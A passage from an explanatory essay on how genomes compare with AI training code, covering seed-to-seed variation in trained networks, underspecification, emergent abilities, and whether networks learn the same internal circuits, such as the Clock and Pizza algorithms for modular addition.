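In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled decades of twin studies covering 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Political attitudes are around 40% heritable, and religious and moral attitudes are also partly heritable. The critics added that a mutation that happens to build brains that avoid dying will spread, however indirect the route from gene to behaviour, without any need to locate the concept of death in the brain.

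The second point correctly describes how evolution selects, but neither point refutes Turner's claim, which is about mechanism. Heritability shows that genetic differences matter, but not how they produce their effects. For example, if some people inherit a stronger dislike of uncertainty, they might tend to find certain political ideas appealing as adults. Twin studies would then show those ideas to be heritable, even though no gene refers to politics. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope accepted that genes may account for about half of the variation in values.

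A genome can also guide the learning of a concept without specifying where in the brain it will form. Newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is nearly always their mother, and from then on they recognise her in detail. A crude innate rule, active at the right moment, is enough to direct this learning. The rule can also misfire, as when the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him. Turner's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that genes pick out an abstract concept directly than against the claim that they reliably lead a brain to acquire it.

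If an AI model's concepts form only during training, reading a line of its reward code may reveal little about what the finished model will care about. Comparing many models whose training setups differ in known ways could still show which differences matter, as twin studies do, even if nobody understands why.

### From chimpanzees to sudden jumps in AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that a modest improvement in an AI system might produce an enormous jump in ability with little warning. He reasons by analogy with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar genomes and brains with the same basic parts, yet only humans have built cities and travelled to the Moon, which suggests to him that a modest redesign of a primate brain can greatly increase its abilities.

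The timing of brain evolution seems to support Zador. He notes that vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, and that the basic organisation of the neocortex was in place by 100 million years ago. The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks, and infers that language and reason may be fairly easy to add once the rest is there.

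Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. It selected chimpanzees' ancestors for surviving and breeding as apes, and skills such as accumulating knowledge across generations contributed little to that. Once those skills began to help with survival and breeding, selection could favour many improvements that had made little difference before, and progress was quick. AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time. They should find the easy improvements early, so Christiano expects progress that may be very fast but has few sudden leaps.

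Christiano's objection assumes that developers are good at noticing easy improvements, but they may overlook some for years. Even so, the biological evidence is weaker than it looks. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at tens of millions of bases, and the changes that researchers have tested in mice had small effects. Nothing suggests that a single mutation produced human intelligence. The change was sudden only on a geological timescale, since it took hundreds of thousands of generations.

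Much of the gap also opened after the brain had mostly stopped changing. People living 50,000 years ago had brains about the size of ours but no writing, farming or metal tools. Their descendants mainly gained a growing stock of knowledge to learn from. In a machine, this would correspond more to better data than to better code, and language models already train on that knowledge.

Recent AI has also gained abilities in a different order from evolution. Zador wrote in 2019 that matching a mouse was the sensible next goal, with human intelligence perhaps a small step beyond. Language models have since learned to write fluently and solve difficult mathematical problems without first acquiring a mouse's skill at moving through the world. Human evolution makes it plausible that an ability can rise steeply after a modest redesign, particularly if nothing had been selecting for that ability before.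 But it is weak evidence about whether a particular change to a training script will have that effect, and experiments on AI systems are a much better guide.

### Where the comparison fails

The greatest difference is where the information comes from. A large language model trains on trillions of words. Even at ten bits per word, one trillion words hold over 1,000 times as much information as a human genome, while the code that processes them is tiny by comparison. An animal's genome contains the results of its ancestors' evolution, so two animals of one species resemble each other in many ways that don't depend on what they learn. By contrast, the same training script can produce a chatbot or a generator of city names, depending on the data. An inspector who ignores a model's data therefore misses most of what shaped it, and loses more accuracy than a geneticist who ignores an animal's upbringing.

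Mitchell and Cheney argue that natural selection has favoured buffering that makes many mutations harmless. Nothing comparable has acted on training scripts for so long, so we can't use the share of harmless mutations in an organism to estimate the share of harmless edits to a script.

Other differences make AI systems easier to study than animals. Anyone with access to a model's weights can read every weight exactly, copy them all in minutes, and change one without changing the rest. Nobody can do this with the synapses of a living brain. An animal's offspring also inherit its genes but not the wiring it acquired by learning.

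Developers can also repeat a training run with the same data, data order and seed, changing only one line of the training code to see what difference it makes. Biologists come closest to this with clones, but even the Amazon mollies in identical tanks differed in behaviour, and no researcher could raise the same fish from the egg again with the same chance events.

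## Does the same training code produce the same model twice?

Two runs of the same training code usually produce models with different weights, even when the data are identical. Karpathy's microgpt is an exception because it fixes its random seed and does its additions one at a time in a set order, so two runs on the same laptop give the same 4,192 weights. Developers of large models can rarely guarantee identical weights. Some behaviours hardly vary between runs despite the different weights, while others appear in one run and not in the next.

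### Where the differences begin

The most obvious source of difference is the seed. It controls the starting weights and the order of the examples. In many recipes it also controls random changes to the examples, such as flipping some images left to right, and which units the program switches off for a training step.

The order of updates matters because each one starts from the weights that the previous one left. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that taking step A and then step B can produce different weights from taking B and then A. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Example A moves it halfway towards 4, and example B moves it halfway towards 8. If A comes first, the weight goes to 2 and then to 5. If B comes first, the weight goes to 4 and stays there.

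Fixing the seed doesn't remove every difference, because computers round. A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that a computer can store in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the result of a sum depends on the order of the steps:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000)  =  1
```

A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine their partial results in whatever order they finish. That order can vary between runs and change how the results are rounded, so the same code with the same seed can give slightly different sums. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a difference of 0.003% in one operation of cuDNN, a widely used library for neural networks. No seed controls this variation,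 but a developer can switch it off, which makes the operations about 15% slower. Rounding can also alter the output of a finished model, but during training each difference enters the weights and carries into all later steps.

### How far one bit can spread

Summers and Dinneen compared these sources by varying them one at a time. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average. Pairs that differed only in cuDNN's rounding disagreed on 10.5%, so tiny differences in arithmetic had about as much effect as new starting weights.

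They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. With every source of randomness fixed, they changed one weight in the first layer by one bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one scored 41.3% and the other 30.9%. At the end of training, after 500 passes, both scored about 90% but had different weights. When Summers and Dinneen repeated this with 100 random one-bit changes, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images.

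This explains why all the sources have similar effects. Any change to the weights sets off the same amplification, and the size of the initial change hardly matters. The exception was a linear model, which has no hidden layers. A one-bit change left all of its test predictions unchanged.

A toy example shows where the amplification comes from. Take a model with one weight, w, and this loss:

```
loss(w) = (w² − 1)²
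```

The loss is zero at two places, w = 1 and w = −1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from w = 0.001 increases w by about 40% per step at first and ends at 1. From w = −0.001, it ends at −1. Near either end, each step removes about four-fifths of the remaining distance, so the effect of moving w from 0.95 to 0.97 soon disappears. A difference of 0.002 at the start therefore changes where training ends, but a difference ten times as large has no lasting effect later. In a linear model like the one Summers and Dinneen trained, the loss has no separate valleys like these, so a small change can't send training into a different one.

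### The butterfly experiment

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when during training a network is this sensitive. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly disturbed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with the same random choices, so any difference at the end came from the disturbance.

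They needed a measure of how far the copies had diverged. The distance between two sets of weights is not enough, because networks can be far apart and still belong to one broad region of good solutions. They therefore also measured the loss barrier. Call the two finished sets of weights W and W′, and consider the straight line of mixtures between them:

```
barrier = the highest value, for α between 0 and 1, of
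          loss(αW + (1−α)W′) − [α loss(W) + (1−α) loss(W′)]
```

With α = 0.5, the mixture averages each weight with its counterpart in the other network. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly along the line. The barrier is the largest amount by which the real loss exceeds that value. In the toy example, the solutions 1 and −1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1, so the barrier between them is 1. If there is almost no barrier, researchers say the two networks are in the same loss basin.

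Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier in a 20-layer network that classifies photographs. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, they had to change the weights by about 10% of their initial scale to produce any barrier.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently, because one may also appear between networks that compute the same thing with their units in a different order. To check this, the researchers reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as they could. The barriers didn't shrink, though the researchers can't rule out a better match. They also found that copies separated by larger barriers produced less similar activity in their last layers when given the same images, which suggests that the networks compute different things.

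Summers and Dinneen had found a much longer sensitive period. They trained identical networks for 50 of the 500 passes before letting the randomness vary, and the final accuracies were almost as spread out as when it varied from the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the runs differ at every later step, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed a network once. The two studies also measured different things, since networks in the same basin can still disagree about individual images.

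#### Does more training make a model stable?

Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained network, which Kwok and colleagues found to be orders of magnitude more stable than a network with random weights. But more pre-training did not always increase stability. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five language tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. In OLMo, a newer model that generates text, longer pre-training could also make fine-tuning on school mathematics problems less stable. The researchers suspect that a model can fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they haven't tested this explanation.

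Larger batches of examples, a slower build-up to the full step size, and a wider network with fewer layers also reduced sensitivity. But a disturbance at the very start of training still produced a barrier when the researchers combined the wider network with the slower build-up.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small difference grows exponentially at first, so it takes about as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 2 to 4. Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between the copies and the barrier throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. "Butterfly effect" is a fair name for the influence of one weight at the start, but "chaos", which people often call this sensitivity, is loose usage. Forecasting methods that assume exponential growth would not fit.

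### Different weights, nearly equal scores

Seeds that produce different weights also produce different test scores, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a seed is better. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) tested whether some seeds are better than others by training an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

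Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs had produced better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not even above average on the second. The high scores came from luck with those particular images, so a developer who trains many copies and keeps the highest-scoring one gains almost nothing on new images.

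The runs do differ, but in which images they get right. One image in the test set was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these successes were independent, both would occur together in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Suppose each of n images behaves like a separate coin toss, with image i coming out wrong in a share εᵢ of the runs. The spread of the total score is then

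```
standard deviation = (1/n) × √( sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) )
```

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149. So almost all the spread in scores comes from independent variation on individual images, which largely cancels out over a big enough test. Jordan estimates that the variance between runs would be about 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

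Training runs that differ only in their random seed produce models with nearly the same average error rate, so a company that cares about that average could use almost any of them. This is less reassuring to someone who cares about one particular input, because changing the seed can change the model's answer to it.

Small test sets make the noise worse. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected medical imaging results in which scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.024, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their simulations suggest that at a typical standard deviation of 0.01, a comparison using one model per method is trustworthy only if one method beats the other by more than 3 percentage points. The studies behind these figures tested on only 16 to 188 cases, so by Jordan's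 reasoning part of the spread is probably noise. Sanchez and colleagues expect the spread to shrink on larger test sets, though perhaps not for particular groups of patients.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Jordan found two exceptions. First, fine-tuning can be unstable. Repeated fine-tuning of the larger version of BERT produced models of truly different quality, while the smaller version showed little real variation. Second, models with nearly the same score on ordinary tests can differ greatly on data unlike the training data.

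*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "underspecification" for this problem. In the toy example, the loss depends only on w², so training does not favour 1 over −1. The two solutions are equivalent until the model receives an input for which the sign of w matters.

In the best-known study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small part added to give the verdict. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

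The models were then tested on sentence pairs that a model would get wrong if it only compared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the models. Some had evidently learned to use word order at least some of the time, while others relied on the shared words. Relying on shared words rarely gave a wrong answer in the training data, so the ordinary test could not show which models did it.

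In this case, the loss barrier corresponds to a difference in behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that dividing the 100 models by loss basin gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by whether they use the shortcut.

#### Fifty language models from one recipe

BERT is old, and its fine-tuned versions choose among fixed labels. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generate text, and repeated all of pre-training for each seed. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. All 50 runs used the same collection of English documents, but each seed also gave the model slightly different pieces of text, because the program shuffles the documents before cutting them into pieces of equal length.

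For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The answers to individual questions were much less so. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At the end of training it was about 0.5. If two models choose among four answers and would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them.

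Agreement had been higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall when they compared the probabilities that models from different seeds give to each next word. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly became more alike again. They probably agree early on because they all begin by learning which words are common, which leaves little room for differences. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never converged again. The models also agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more specific meanings.

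In two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, accuracy was clearly out of line with the other seeds, and the loss had suddenly jumped during training. Developers watch for such jumps, so they would probably notice this kind of failure. But they could not have told from the training loss which of the 100 BERT models had learned the shortcut.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Differences between seeds can be especially large when a model is barely big enough, or has barely enough data, to learn something. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, some runs solved most of the 40-digit problems, others solved hardly any, and few fell in between.

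This clustering can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and a larger network raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Researchers who train only one model of each size may see this jump and conclude that the smaller network can't learn the task, even though it succeeds in 40% of runs.

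Zhao and colleagues also looked at English grammar, using a task where two rules fit the training examples equally well. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, you move "does" to the front. A model could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is correct, or the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The correct rule turns "The unicorn that can sing does move" into "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while the simpler one turns it into "Can the unicorn that sing does move?"

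The researchers trained 80 networks per setting and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each applied one rule consistently. With three layers, most scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. The larger networks were individually more systematic but differed more from one another. Changing the other sentences in the training data altered how often networks learned each rule, but even with the most favourable mixture, some runs did not learn the correct one.

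Zhao and colleagues still found clusters when they replaced all-or-nothing marking, in which one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong, with the loss on the test problems, which can vary continuously. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the marking. The loss on the training data, however, formed a single smooth hump across runs, so a developer who monitored only that number could not tell the successful runs from the failed ones.

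The evidence for larger language models is less direct, because the researchers partly retrained existing models instead of pre-training many new ones. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced some of the last weights with random ones, and continued training on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each setting. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions of the model with half a billion weights failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, some still failed and others scored at least 25%, the result expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or better. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10%. In this experiment, more question data and a larger model both made the outcome reliable, but the researchers randomised only the last layers and mainly tested whether models relearned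 a format.

### What stays the same from seed to seed

Average scores over many tasks are the most stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds was 0.41 to 0.56 percentage points for two sets of models with 1.34 billion weights, and 0.03 to 0.09 for two with 3.33 billion. This suggests larger models vary less, but three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. For one of the larger sets, choosing a different random sample of documents shifted the score by 0.45 points, five times as much as changing the training seed.

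Large effects of the training recipe also persist when the seed changes. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for training, using five seeds for each and models with 400 million weights. Every run with the better data outscored every run with the other data, with a lowest score of 0.148 against a highest of 0.145.

The same is true of behaviour that training directly encourages. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, to strengthen or weaken its preference for one sentence construction over another. The preference moved in the intended direction with all five seeds, by 0.66 to 0.84 on their scale when strengthened and by 0.38 to 0.49 when weakened. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs. Models rewarded for passing small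 tests alone wrote more programs that were too slow for large inputs, while those trained with the full tests wrote fewer slow programs but more incorrect ones. This trade-off appeared across seeds in models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Small effects on narrow tests are much less reliable. Two of these projects tested the same trick, which is to train a model briefly on an artificial language of matching brackets before training it on real text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the trick improved the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one run could have concluded that it harms grammar or that it helps. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the trick on several languages, with models of 154 million weights or more. Across three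 runs of each set-up, the trick made learning more efficient in some runs and less efficient in others, and only one set-up brought a consistent improvement.

Models trained with the same code can also answer individual questions differently, or learn different rules when the training data fit both. An ability near the limit of what a model can learn may appear in one run and not in another. Even models that perform alike can differ. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that language models retain a "fingerprint" of their training seed. Whether models that behave alike also use the same internal method is a separate question.

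All these figures come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, because repeating a training run costs as much as the original. van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights for this reason, and the largest set of repeated pre-training runs they mention has ten models with 7 billion weights each. When a company trains its largest model only once, an outsider cannot tell which of the model's behaviours come from the training recipe and which would have changed with another seed.

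## Do near-identical training runs learn the same internal method?

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 BERT models that scored alike on ordinary sentence pairs, and only unusual pairs showed which models relied on words the two sentences shared. If two networks give the same answer to every possible input, a researcher can tell them apart only by examining how they compute it.

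Finding the circuits in a network takes a lot of work, so researchers usually examine only one network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically doesn't know whether it also exists in the next larger model, in a copy trained from another seed, or at an earlier stage of training. The universality hypothesis is the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If it is true, what researchers learn from one network carries over to others; otherwise, they have to start again with each one.

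### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-studied test case is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do modular addition with 59 numbers instead of twelve. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and many of the networks correctly answered all the sums held back for testing.

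The network first looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, for each of the two inputs. In many of the trained networks, the 59 embeddings lay on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, although nobody had programmed this.

The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call Clock adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it has to multiply:

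```
cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B
```

For 240° and 210°, these formulas give 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. Ordinary layers, which only add up weighted inputs and replace negative sums with zero, are poorly suited to multiplying one input by another. Transformers also have attention, which sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so it can compute the products that Clock needs.

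The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies inside the circle at 225°, half of 450°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. For example, 1 + 2 is also 3, and its midpoint lies at 45°, opposite 225°. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza, and each answer has two opposite slices.

To get from half the sum to the whole sum, the network has to double the angle. It can do this approximately without multiplying the inputs, because for any angle t

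```
|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t
```

and ordinary layers can compute absolute values, since |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s).

Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so they contain no information about the answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

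### Telling the two apart

On each circle, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

```
Clock:   cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

Both scores are highest when c is correct, but Pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart. They grouped the sums by the difference a − b, measured how much the correct answer's score varied within each group, and divided by its variation over all sums. A low result suggests Pizza, because the difference largely determines the score. The result was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network.

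A second measure compares the effect of slightly changing the embedding of a with the effect of slightly changing the embedding of b. The Pizza method uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects should match. The similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

Because of this difference, the two networks performed differently when Zhong and colleagues damaged them. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles left, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network 100%. Someone who knew only that the intact networks gave the same answers could not have predicted these results.

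To see which settings produce which algorithm, they varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use, from none (every position counts equally) to all of it. Most of the circular networks used Pizza below a certain level of attention and Clock above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Near the threshold, a small change in attention or width can therefore change which algorithm a network learns while its test score stays at 100%. Some networks fell between the two algorithms, possibly because some of their circles worked like Clock and others like Pizza.

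Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure a robust regularity of modular-addition studies, and cites Zhong and colleagues' study as one of them. The study's strict criterion for a circle may explain part of the discrepancy. Some of the rejected embeddings formed Lissajous-like curves, which result from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so those networks may have used similar components in a different arrangement.

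### Are Clock and Pizza one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about reconstructing a number from its remainders. For 8 + 7 on a twelve-hour clock, the sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second narrows it to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer must be 3.

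This doesn't work exactly with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and several together single out one number. The Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had three circles, on which consecutive numbers were 3, 17 and 44 places apart. If we ignore Pizza's extra factor, the correct answer scores 1 on the first circle and the next number up scores 0.95, so the two are hard to tell apart. Added over all three circles, their scores are 3 and 0.69.

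One testable prediction of the proposal is that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, and McCracken and colleagues found this in networks with and without attention. When they used 66 numbers, which can be divided evenly into groups, the networks tended to use circles that matched those groups. The researchers also replaced the activity of first-layer neurons with fitted waves, one depending on a and one on b, and the networks remained accurate in a large share of the settings tested.

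None of this shows that Clock and Pizza work the same way in detail. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. Such a general description can cover both algorithms even if one multiplies and the other takes averages.

In a follow-up by an overlapping group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that Clock hardly ever occurs in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the first-layer activity for each pair of inputs. If the Clock network had already added the angles, the points should have formed a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as one would expect from adding or averaging two points on a circle. Hundreds of networks that they trained gave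 similar results.

They also tested a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. It scored at the Clock end of both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, even though it has no attention to multiply with. A Clock-like score therefore doesn't prove that a network adds angles by multiplying. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the measures mainly detect whether individual neurons treat the two inputs alike, which neurons can do to varying degrees.

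The paper's data don't entirely support the idea that the two kinds of network are the same. Networks with full attention differed statistically from those without it on both measures, although the groups overlapped. Some first-layer neurons in the full-attention networks also contained a wave that depends on a + b, which Clock would produce. The paper also concludes in an appendix that both kinds of transformer are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that they form the disc produced by vector addition.

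Researchers could settle this by replacing the first-layer neurons of clearly Clock-like networks with the fitted waves and checking whether the scores depend on a − b. Accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, since both algorithms can get every answer right. If the scores still didn't depend on a − b, multiplication would be unnecessary to explain the Clock-like pattern. If they began to depend on it, the parts that the fitted waves left out would be responsible for a real difference in method. For now, the evidence favours one family of solutions that vary by degree, rather than two separate algorithms.

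### When the order of examples decides the outcome

Even if all these networks use the same general method, they can use different circles. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an experiment in which the order of the training examples influenced which circles a network used, and apparently also whether it learned to add at all. The task was modular addition with 9,973 numbers, and the training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs (0.3%).

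LeDoux trained four copies of a two-layer transformer with the same starting weights, data and settings, and varied only the order of the training examples, which were pairs of numbers. The first run grouped the pairs by the remainder when the first number is divided by 99. The second used a random order that stayed the same on every pass through the data. The third reshuffled the pairs before each pass, which is the normal practice, and the fourth sorted them by their answers.

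```
order                      accuracy on new sums
grouped by remainder       99.5% after 487 passes
random, same every pass    99.5% after 659 passes
reshuffled every pass      0.30% after 5,000 passes
sorted by answer           0.01% after 5,000 passes (chance)
```

The reshuffled network had memorised its training examples. LeDoux's explanation for the difference starts from how each update alters the next gradient. To a first approximation, when example B follows example A,

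```
gradient of B after A ≈ gradient of B before A
                        − step size × curvature of B × gradient of A
```

where the curvature is how fast B's gradient changes as the weight changes. In the previous section's example, where A pulls a single weight from 0 towards 4 and B pulls it towards 8, the starting gradients are −4 and −8, the curvature is 1 and the step size is 0.5. B's gradient after A is then −8 − 0.5 × 1 × (−4) = −6. The added 2 comes entirely from the order. LeDoux suggests that such contributions largely cancel out when the order changes on every pass, but accumulate when it stays the same.

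The evidence for the fixed orders is fairly good. LeDoux tested each order with six seeds, which also selected different training pairs. The random fixed order succeeded every time within 700 passes, and the grouped order succeeded five times and stalled at 20% to 25% in the sixth run. But LeDoux used only one seed for the reshuffled network. Even if reshuffling worked as often as the fixed orders did (11 runs out of 12), a single run would fail about 8% of the time. LeDoux argues that the failure fits earlier research on reshuffled data, but several more runs would be a better check. So would an independent replication, since the paper is a single-author preprint.

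The effect also depends on how scarce the data are. With 97 numbers and 26.5% of the possible pairs, reshuffling also worked, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster, again with one seed. LeDoux adds that fixed orders may help here because almost any fixed sequence of these numbers contains a periodic pattern that suits the task, which may not be true of other tasks.

The internal methods of the successful networks are more relevant to universality. With the grouped order, the network learned waves with a frequency of 101 (9,973 divided by 99, rounded), followed by 202, 404 and so on. The frequency of 101 became dominant with all six seeds, including the one that stalled. In the main run with the random fixed order, the network first settled on 2,205, which has no connection with 99. Both networks represented numbers as combinations of waves, but a researcher who had found the frequencies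 in one could not have used them to interpret the other.

### Circuits in language models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar pattern in language models. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The Pythia models were trained on the same data, and their developers published 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved at successive stages of training.

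Their main example was a task in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the signals on all other connections with those from a sentence with the opposite answer.

Most of the important parts were attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. In the model with 160 million weights, the circuit works in three steps. First, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others then use this to steer attention away from "John". Finally, "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output, while another type of head lowers the score of "John".

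The heads that did these jobs changed during training. One head in the fifth layer became a name mover after the model had read about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, though the model could still do the task. When heads lost a function, others took it over. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the performance depended on each of the three steps. Once the circuit had formed, these figures remained fairly stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The larger models used largely the same steps, with small differences, such as a type of head for detecting repeated words that the 160-million-weight model's circuit lacked.

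The checkpoints are weak evidence about whether separate training runs agree, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. Comparing model sizes is more informative, since models of different sizes can't share starting weights, but all the models came from one family with nearly the same recipe. The tests were also designed around the circuit in one fully trained model, so they could confirm that the same steps mattered elsewhere but were less suited to revealing a different method. Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm in detail for only this task, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

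### When the tool depends on its own seed

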